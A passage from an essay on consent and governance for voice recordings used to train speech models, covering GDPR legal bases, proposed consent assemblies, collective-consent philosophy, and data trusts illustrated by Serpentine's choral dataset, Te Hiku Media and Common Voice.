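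Two other California cases show that these disputes are easier when the facts are narrower. In September 2026 a judge dismissed a voiceprint suit against Meta because the user had authorised the company to use his data, as Kimery (2026) reported in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*. In October another judge let the former NPR host David Greene continue his suit over a single NotebookLM voice, according to *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026). Unlike Greene, the Chicago plaintiffs have no particular AI voice to compare with their own.

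### Training without consent under the GDPR

BIPA normally requires a signed release before a company collects a voiceprint. The GDPR is more flexible, and consent is only one of its six legal bases for using personal data. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the company or someone else. Kyi and colleagues note that companies often turn to another basis for data they have already collected, because it's too late to ask for consent.

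In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board accepted that developers can sometimes train AI models on the basis of legitimate interests. The developer must have a lawful and genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. In May 2025 an appeal court in Cologne applied this reasoning when it refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta had told users about its plans and let them object.

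European rules are stricter for biometric data that a company processes *for the purpose* of uniquely identifying someone, and usually require the person's explicit consent or one of a few narrow exceptions. A voice developer could reply that it computes embeddings to teach a model how people sound, not to find out who they are. That argument might work in Europe, but it would be weaker under *Delgado*, where the court focused on what the data could be used for.

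A European company can lawfully train on some recordings without consent, though it has to justify each case. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus amendments, which would make legitimate interests easier to rely on for AI, but they aren't in force yet.

The second test, whether the developer needs the data, deserves more attention than it gets. To match the 500,000 hours behind Confucius4-TTS, a company would need 50,000 donors who each recorded ten hours, and at $50 an hour it would pay them $25 million. Google could easily afford that, though a university couldn't. The recordings might be less varied than what people post online, and matching a model trained on ten times as many hours would cost ten times as much. Still, the objection that there were too many people to ask applies mostly to recordings a company has already scraped. It doesn't show that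 nobody could build a good voice model from recordings of people who agreed.

The GDPR also gives people a right to object when a company relies on legitimate interests to use their data, but someone who doesn't know her voice is in a collection can't exercise that right. Companies that get personal data from a source other than the person concerned must normally tell that person, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort. A developer with recordings of a million unnamed speakers will probably invoke that exception.

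### How a consent assembly would work

Kyi and colleagues propose to ask a small group to decide for everyone. Their *consent assembly* is modelled on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland used to discuss abortion and same-sex marriage. It would go roughly like this:

1. A company or regulator submits a written request that describes the planned use of the data, the reasons for it and its likely effects. A data protection authority might run the assembly.
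2. The organisers invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. From those who volunteer, a second lottery picks about 30 to 200 who match the population in age, gender, income and so on, and perhaps in how much they care about privacy.
3. Members learn about the subject from companies, regulators, lawyers and campaigners, and question them.
4. They deliberate in small groups and together, with a neutral facilitator. They consider one purpose at a time, such as training image generators, and can negotiate terms with the companies.
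5. They accept the use, reject it, or accept it on conditions, such as a limit on how long companies may keep the data. A recommendation needs at least 75% support.
6. When the technology or the law changes, a new group of members looks at the question again. After a rejection, a company can revise its proposal and ask another assembly.

An assembly's decision wouldn't automatically bind anyone. Regulators and companies would have to explain publicly why they weren't following it.

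If 60% accept and 40% reject, neither side wins under the 75% threshold. The sensible default is that the company doesn't get permission, since it is the one asking.

An assembly could also approve a use by chance. Suppose 70% of the public would accept a use after hearing all the evidence, just short of the 75% required. An assembly of 100 people drawn at random would still reach 75% about 16% of the time. If the company made five requests and public support stayed the same, it would have a 59% chance of at least one approval. Choosing members to match the makeup of the population would reduce this chance somewhat, and requiring a minimum wait between requests would reduce it more.

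Kyi and colleagues illustrate the idea with a start-up that wants to train an image generator on pictures from several social media platforms. The platforms plan to sell only images from users who once agreed to "sharing data with third parties". They can't trace everyone in the pictures, so they ask for an assembly. The data protection authority selects users and non-users for it, and runs a second assembly of women and racialised people because AI systems have often harmed them. The general assembly refuses. Many members say people who uploaded photos years ago couldn't have agreed to a technology they had never heard of.

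Kyi and colleagues invented the start-up, the members and the vote. An expert on citizens' assemblies checked whether the procedure was realistic, but the fictional refusal isn't evidence that real people would refuse. The members refuse because the *individuals* never validly consented, and if that settles the matter, it's not clear why the proposal needs an assembly.

### What people say about training without consent

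The best available hint of how a real assembly might vote is a survey published in November 2026. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) asked people to rate, from strong disagreement to strong agreement on a five-point scale, whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among 212 members of the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour. Among 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI, 64% were against and 31% in favour.

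The sample is poor, since Loakman and Lin recruited people in 2025 through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media and a site where people swap surveys, and most respondents lived in Europe. People who dislike AI training may well have been more likely to respond. The question was also about copyright holders, and the publisher often owns an audiobook's copyright rather than the narrator. Even so, a gap of 90 to 4 is too large to dismiss, and most respondents who build these systems were against it too.

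An assembly's members would learn more than survey respondents do, and might move towards the practitioners' view. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners are partly influenced by their own careers, so learning might not move members that far. Even if it did, and the assembly ended up with 31% in favour and 64% against, neither side would reach 75%. Some people who object to training without consent might accept an assembly's decision as consent, but nobody has asked them.

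### Can a group consent for someone who objects?

Suppose an assembly of 100 people votes 80 to 20 to let companies train voice models on public recordings. Does that vote count as consent from Dorcus, who wasn't selected for the assembly and objects?

The argument for letting the assembly's vote settle the matter is that the effects are shared. One narrator's refusal barely changes what a model can do, and her neighbour's agreement exposes her to the result anyway. If nobody can control the outcome alone, it makes sense to decide together. The assembly's members would also know far more than someone who clicks through a website's terms, and they could bargain for conditions that no single narrator could get. The assembly can also include people whom nobody else would ask, such as those who appear in other people's photos.

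These are good reasons to make a decision collectively, but they don't show that Dorcus consented to it. When a town votes to put fluoride in its water, the residents who voted no haven't agreed, but the town has authority to act anyway. Whether the assembly had Dorcus's consent or only the authority to act without it affects what it owes her afterwards. She would have no complaint if it had given her consent, but if it has overruled her, it might still owe her something, just as a government pays a homeowner whose land it takes for a railway.

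John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a majority can bind a dissenter because he agreed to join the community and accept its decisions. A performer who joins a union makes a similar agreement, but Dorcus didn't make one by recording audiobooks. Random selection doesn't make the assembly's members her representatives either, because she didn't choose them and can't dismiss them. Kyi and colleagues point to a Californian law that lets an agent make data requests for someone else, but that person has authorised the agent.

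The strongest objection to collective consent is that a face and a voice are personal. A vote by nine housemates can't authorize a company to clone the tenth's face or voice, and neither could a vote by nine million. Accepting such a vote would be the same mistake as letting someone who uploads an interview consent for the guest. Robert Nozick made a related point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with the story of a slave whose master is gradually replaced by 10,000 people voting on what he may do, and who isn't freed by getting a vote among them.

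Nozick's story may prove too much, since it would also count against ordinary democratic laws. Majorities do decide some limits on what people can claim, as when legislatures set how long copyright lasts or when a newspaper may print someone's photograph. So a lot depends on whether Dorcus has a claim against the particular use. Her claim against a replica is about as strong as such claims get, and no majority can waive it. Her claim against a base model that never reproduces her is weaker, and a legislature might reasonably decide that it gives way to some public benefit, with payment to the people affected. But that would be a law limiting her rights, and the legislature shouldn't call it her consent. A company also shouldn't be able to get the same result by requesting an assembly.

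An assembly would also be an odd body to make such a law. Citizens' assemblies normally exclude anyone with a personal or professional interest in the question. That rule would exclude narrators, who have the most to lose. Read strictly, it would exclude everyone, because everyone has a personal interest in how their voice is used. Kyi and colleagues suggest separate assemblies for groups with special concerns, whose decisions would cover the rest of the group. This would give narrators a say, but a majority of narrators can't waive Dorcus's claim any more than a general assembly can.

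The law mostly treats consent as the individual's to give. BIPA requires a release from the person or her legally authorised representative, and the GDPR defines consent in terms of the wishes of the person the data is about. Kyi and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could add an assembly's decision as a new legal basis. Creating a separate basis would be more honest than treating the assembly's decision as consent.

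### A power to forbid

An assembly could instead have the power to forbid a use but not to override a person's refusal. A developer would then need permission from both the assembly and the person to train on that person's recordings. If the assembly approved a use but Dorcus refused, the developer would have to leave out her recordings. If the assembly forbade the use, no developer could train for it, even with Dorcus's consent.

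Medical research already works this way in some places. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* says researchers may consult community leaders where appropriate, but may not enrol a capable adult who hasn't freely agreed. Some Native American tribes have their own boards that can reject a study, though approval doesn't oblige any member to give blood. Such a board might have stopped the migration research that offended the Havasupai, including members who had given no samples.

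The assembly's veto would overrule willing donors such as Michael Caine, so before using it the assembly should have to identify a harm to other people, such as the fraud that publishing a powerful cloning model might allow. Finding synthetic voices creepy shouldn't be enough to stop someone with motor neurone disease from banking her voice.

It is harder to decide what to do about people who have neither agreed nor refused, who make up most of a large collection. A rule against overriding refusals doesn't cover them. For replicas, silence should clearly count as refusal, but the answer is less obvious for base models. Treating silence as refusal means developers have to pay donors or find volunteers, which the larger companies can afford. If silence counts as consent once an assembly has approved, small developers and universities can use much more speech, but most of the people recorded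 will never have heard of the vote.

The second option might be defensible for a model that stays on its developer's servers, serves a narrow public purpose and can't reproduce the donors' voices, though its defenders would have to justify it by public benefit instead of consent. They would also need a way to honour refusals. Dorcus can ask a developer to leave out her audiobooks, which carry her name. But to find her voice in an unlabelled podcast clip, the developer would have to compare every speaker in the collection with a sample of her voice. That might mean making voiceprints of all of them, including people who never agreed to that either.

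## Trusts that hold voices for their donors

After a consent assembly votes and disbands, someone still has to keep the recordings, answer developers who ask for them and deal with those who break the terms. Lovo did this itself, although it had strong incentives to do it badly. *Trusteeship* gives the job to a body with a legal or moral duty to act for the donors or for a named purpose.

### What a trustee owes

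In English law and the many legal systems that borrowed from it, a *trust* separates control of property from the benefit of it. The *settlor* hands over the property, and the *trustee* must manage it for the *beneficiaries*. For example, a grandmother might leave her house to a solicitor to hold for her grandchildren. The solicitor becomes the legal owner, but he can't move in or sell the house cheaply to his brother.

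A trustee must follow the terms of the trust, take reasonable care, keep the property separate from his own and account for what he does with it. He also owes the beneficiaries loyalty, which makes him a *fiduciary*. He may not profit from his position, or act where his interests conflict with theirs, unless they or the terms allow it. Courts apply this rule strictly. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee renewed it for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits to the child.

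A company with an ordinary contract may pursue its own interests within the terms. If it breaks them, the donor can usually claim only what she lost, which may be very little, whereas she could claim a disloyal trustee's profits. A trustee's own creditors also generally cannot take trust property. If Lovo had held Paul Lehrman's recordings in trust for him, nobody could have sold them to pay Lovo's debts, and a buyer who knew about the trust would have had to respect it. His cloned voice would have had the same protection if the trust's terms clearly covered it. A promise on a company's website protects donors less than a trust or a contract does, because the company can often rewrite it.

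In *The Charitable Trust as a Model for Genomic Biobanks* (2003), David and Richard Winickoff proposed trusts as an alternative to letting companies own collections of patients' tissue. Delacroix and Lawrence proposed a version for personal data in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019). People would pool their legal rights over their data, and trustees with an obligation of "undivided loyalty" would exercise those rights for them.

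| | Winickoff and Winickoff | Delacroix and Lawrence |
|---|---|---|
| Settlor | The person who gives tissue | The person whom the data describe |
| What the trustee holds | The donor's property interest in the tissue | Rights over data, such as the right to see or erase them |
| Beneficiary | The general public | The people who pooled their rights |
| Who can enforce the duties | Usually a public official, such as an attorney general | The beneficiaries |

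The choice of beneficiary matters a great deal to a voice donor. A trustee for the public might license her recordings for a use she dislikes because it would help many other people, whereas a trustee for the donors would have to put the donors' interests first.

Both versions need property or rights that a trustee can hold. British performers have transferable rights in recordings of their performances, which a trustee can hold. Data protection rights are harder to put in trust. A person probably can't give away her right to have data erased, though she can authorise someone to use it for her.

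### The choirs in *The Call*

The musicians Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst made Holly+, a model of Herndon's voice, before they began *The Call*, an exhibition that opened at London's Serpentine gallery in autumn 2024. They wrote a book of hymns and singing exercises as training material, then recorded 15 community choirs around the UK singing it.

Each choir stood around eight soloists, who wore headset microphones. Four more microphones picked up the whole choir, and another in the middle recorded sound from every direction. Serpentine's *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset* lists 483 recordings, totaling about 240 gigabytes. Herndon and Dryhurst trained models on the recordings with the French music research institute IRCAM and engineers at Stability AI.

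*My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes how Serpentine tried to let the singers govern the recordings. It is an insider account, since Jennifer Ding was the project's data steward and the choirs' contact. She explained how training works over video calls, then surveyed the singers. While 4% were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst making a model for the exhibition, more than 25% were uncomfortable with other people training on the recordings. About 92% wanted credit for their choir and 34% for themselves. The paper reports more than 100 responses from *each* choir, which is hard to reconcile with its description of "hundreds" of singers in total. More than 100 responses altogether seems more likely.

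The singers could also vote on statements about who should be allowed to use the recordings, and for what. Of the 37 people who took part, around 90% agreed to share the recordings with anyone who complied with the licence, but two of the three groups of like-minded voters opposed public release and commercial use.

Serpentine then set up a company to act as what it calls a *trusted data intermediary*. The company signs a contract with the singers that covers permitted uses, security, credit and pay. Soloists can also authorise it to exercise their data protection rights. ODI's *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people* warns that people use labels such as "data trust" for quite different arrangements. Serpentine is fairly careful about this and puts "Trust" in quotation marks in the title of its *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025).

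So the singers mostly have a contract with a friendly company. The soloists may also be owed fiduciary duties, because English law normally treats someone who acts for another person as a fiduciary.

Serpentine's licence (2025) allows developers to train models for their own non-commercial art, research, teaching or private use. They may not pass on the recordings or extract a soloist's voice. Commercial use requires permission from Serpentine, which can refuse or add conditions. The singers' preferences helped shape these rules, but the licence gives the singers no vote on individual requests.

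When a licence ends, the developer must delete the recordings immediately, but the licence doesn't require it to delete models trained on them. The developer must publish any model under a standard Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use, which nobody can revoke for people who follow its terms. Serpentine therefore has fairly tight control over the recordings but hardly any over published models. By May 2025 it had released only a preview of the dataset, about 6 gigabytes, to people who shared their contact details and accepted the dataset's licence.

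Shortly before the exhibition closed, members of the public added their voices to the training data at a last recording session, as a film from Serpentine's *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst* shows. Between October 2025 and January 2026, visitors in Berlin could hear music from Linked Diffusion, a model trained on the choirs and the artists' own sound archive, according to KW Institute for Contemporary Art's *Starmirror* (2025). This use, in another exhibition by the same two artists, was close to what nearly all the singers had been comfortable with.

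The Berlin show also recorded visitors for a new "public choral dataset". When it moved to Düsseldorf in June 2026, people could sing in the training sessions with only an exhibition ticket and no registration, according to Kunstsammlung Nordrhein-Westfalen's *K21 Starmirror Training Performance in the exhibition "Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst"* (2026). A visitor who changes her mind will have trouble showing which voice in the crowd is hers.

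### Te Hiku Media and Common Voice

Te Hiku Media, a tribal broadcaster and charity in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software that could transcribe te reo Māori, the Māori language. It first asked elders to come to the station and read phrases aloud, then ran a public campaign for more speakers. In ten days more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which came to more than 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The resulting system is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English.

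Te Hiku Media holds the recordings under a *Kaitiakitanga licence*. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, or looking after something for a community without owning it in the usual sense. In the terms for Rongo, its pronunciation app, Te Hiku promises to use people's recordings only in ways that fit Māori customs and help to revive, preserve and promote the language. Keoni Mahelona, who helped to build the system at Te Hiku, adds in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022) that benefits should return to the community the data came from.

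Te Hiku also bars outsiders from using its speech software for surveillance or tracking, or to build their own Māori-language collections (Kukutai, 2024, *Science*). Its reason is that open data mostly benefits those who already have the engineers and computers to exploit it, and colonisation left Māori with fewer of both.

Common Voice started from nearly the opposite view. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, launched it in 2017 because only a few big companies had enough recorded speech to build good speech recognition software. Volunteers read sentences aloud, and other volunteers check the recordings. Mozilla released the results under CC0, a legal tool that gives up copyright as far as the law allows.

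| | Choral dataset | Te Hiku's Māori speech | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 483 recordings of 15 choirs and a public session | More than 300 hours from the campaign | More than 30,000 hours in over 120 languages by 2024 |
| Who decides on uses | Serpentine, under contracts with the singers | Te Hiku, as guardian | Whoever downloads the speech |
| Main terms | Non-commercial use only, unless Serpentine agrees | Use must benefit Māori and their language | Any purpose, but users must not try to identify speakers |

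Mozilla has since moved some way towards Te Hiku's position. In October 2025 it began distributing Common Voice through the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities that supply other datasets can set their own terms. The change doesn't affect older copies of Common Voice, because a CC0 release is permanent.

CC0 costs almost nothing to run, and it lets a student in Nairobi use the same speech as Google without asking anyone. Te Hiku itself benefited from openness when it built an early recogniser with DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech software. But Common Voice's volunteers, like LibriVox's narrators, can't stop developers from using their recordings for voice cloning. In *Revising research practices for singing data collection*, Cotton, Holzapfel and colleagues raise the same concern about recordings of singers, which they find researchers increasingly treat as a free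 commodity. They call for licences that protect the singers' identities in later uses.

Nobody can take back a collection once it is public, so guardianship seems the better default for voices. The case for it is weaker when a language has no organisation like Te Hiku, because without open data that language would probably have no software at all.

### Companies as fiduciaries

A simpler idea is to leave the recordings with the company and give it a trustee's duties. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has argued since the mid-2010s that online platforms should be *information fiduciaries*. People have to trust these companies with their secrets, much as they trust doctors and lawyers, so the companies should owe them similar loyalty.

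Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized this proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argue that directors of American companies already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If a platform makes money by keeping users hooked and selling advertisers access to them, its directors can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. A doctor who earned most of his income that way couldn't be loyal to his patients. Khan and Pozen also think the duty would be too vague to change much and could distract lawmakers from stronger remedies, such as breaking up dominant companies.

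Balkin answers the point about directors by saying that the law can rank the duties. Directors must already obey pollution laws that cost shareholders money, and a duty to users could work the same way. This is a good answer to that point, but it doesn't help much with the vagueness of a duty of loyalty to users. A duty that ruled out targeted advertising would abolish the business, and it's hard to say what a duty that allowed it would add to ordinary consumer law.

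The criticism applies to some of a voice company's decisions more than others. A company that pays an actor each time it sells a clip in her voice earns more when she does, so a duty of loyalty wouldn't threaten its business. But the company's and the actor's interests diverge over how to split the money, whether to use her recordings for the next base model and whether to publish the weights. She most needs someone on her side for these decisions, and a body without shareholders would be better placed to make them.

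But removing the shareholders doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Serpentine commissioned *The Call* and also runs the body that decides who else may use the choirs' recordings. If Herndon and Dryhurst asked Serpentine to approve an ambitious sequel, it would have an obvious reason to agree. Te Hiku develops products from the speech it guards, though it answers to many of the people who donated that speech. An independent trustee, perhaps with some members elected by donors, would help in both cases.

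A loyal trustee can also make a mistake. Courts generally don't overturn a decision that a trustee made honestly and with proper care, so donors have to accept some bad decisions. Trustees' duties also don't restrain everyone who gets access, as UK Biobank, a charity whose trustees have such duties, found in 2026.

### When donors disagree

Delacroix and Lawrence propose many trusts with different policies, so that donors who disagree can join different trusts and switch later. A cautious narrator could join a trust that licenses voices only for medical devices, while her colleague joins one that sells to advertisers. This works well for people who record alone, because each trust can remove a departing member's files.

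Individual withdrawal doesn't suit choirs. The room microphones recorded everyone at once, so deleting one alto's voice means deleting every take she sang in. The 483 recordings came from 16 sessions, about 30 per session, so one withdrawal could remove around 6% of the collection. If one person from each session withdrew, nothing would remain. The singers' strong preference for credit by choir suggests that many of them see the recordings as joint work. It seems reasonable for a choir to decide as a unit, provided that everyone knew this before singing.

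Small trusts are also expensive per donor. Suppose a trust needs $100,000 a year for a part-time steward, a lawyer, secure storage and an audit. With 500 donors, that is $200 each a year. ElevenLabs has paid out an average of roughly $1,100 per library voice in total, and the trust would use up that much in five and a half years. With 50,000 donors the cost falls to $2 each, but a trust of that size will include people whose views differ widely. It will also be more remote from them, since nobody can talk to 50,000 people on a video call as Ding could with choir members.

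Charity can fill the funding gap for a while. A gallery, research grants and two groups of lawyers supported *The Call*. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice, based on a speaker named Katipa, that runs on computing donated by a company in Wellington. The donation covers one year, after which someone will have to pay for the computing.

### After a model gets out

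A trustee controls only what it holds, so a trust's terms matter most before anyone trains or publishes a model. Te Hiku forbids customers from using its transcription tool to build Māori datasets, but it would struggle to detect a customer who saved the transcripts. Te Hiku can cut off a customer it catches because the tool runs as an online service.

A guardian can also do little about recordings it doesn't hold. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, on more than 1,300 hours of audio labelled as Māori, which it had found without going through Te Hiku. That was over four times the 300 hours Te Hiku had guarded. Te Hiku publicly called Whisper a case study in colonisation.

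A trust for voices should therefore keep the trained models as well as the recordings, and developers could pay to use them. This costs more, and some developers will prefer to take recordings from the internet for free. But if a developer broke its agreement, the trust, unlike most individual narrators, would have the money and records to ask a court to order it to stop.

### Loyalty to donors and harm to strangers

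Trustees' loyalty to donors can make matters worse for third parties. Suppose a company offers the trustees for 7,000 narrators $50 million for permission to train a cloning model on the narrators' voices and publish it. Nearly all the added risk falls on strangers. The trustees may think the deal is wicked, but their job is to serve the donors.

In the English pension case *Cowan v Scargill* (1984), trustees appointed by the mineworkers' union refused to approve an investment plan unless it excluded foreign investments and industries that competed with coal. The judge held that pension trustees must normally seek the best financial return for the beneficiaries, even if they must set aside their own moral and political views. Trustees for narrators could well receive similar advice about the $50 million.

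The settlors can avoid this by writing the trust's terms differently. They could forbid any release that is likely to help fraudsters, or tell the trustees to weigh harm to outsiders. Many donors would probably agree to such terms, and trustees could then refuse the money without being disloyal. A charitable trust has less need of them because its beneficiary is the public, which includes the people scammers call. But a charity's purpose may be to preserve a language rather than to prevent fraud, and a company that dislikes a strict trust can go to a lax one. An aggregate-harm limit would therefore have to come from outside the trusts and bind all of them.

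### Does a trust replace consent?

A trust mostly moves consent earlier. The donor agrees once to give her recordings to a particular trustee for a particular purpose, which is broad consent with a better guarantee.

A trustee can't supply missing consent, because people can give a trust only what they have the right to give. If Lovo had handed Lehrman's recordings to a scrupulous charity, the charity would have needed his permission just as much as Lovo did.

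For the Māori voice, the speaker's consent may not have been enough. Te Taka Keegan, the computer scientist leading the work at the University of Waikato, decided not to release the model publicly. He is instead discussing its guardianship with the three tribes Katipa belongs to, and says this should rest with them "rather than the university". On this view, the voice represents a language and a line of ancestors as well as one woman's identity, so other people have a stake in it.

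This is plausible as a limit on the university, whose only claim to the voice is that it built the model, but more troubling as a limit on Katipa. If she wanted to license her own voice for an audiobook and the tribes refused, they would need to identify a harm to other people, and her speaking their language wouldn't be one. They would have a better reason to refuse if anyone could use the model to produce unlimited bad Māori or to imitate elders on the phone.

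Governments could also create trusts for people who were never asked for consent. A public trustee might take over the speech that developers have already scraped, demand to see the developers' records, charge them for using the speech and pay the speakers it could find. The speakers would probably be better off than they are now, but as with an assembly's vote, the arrangement would rest on legislation rather than their consent.
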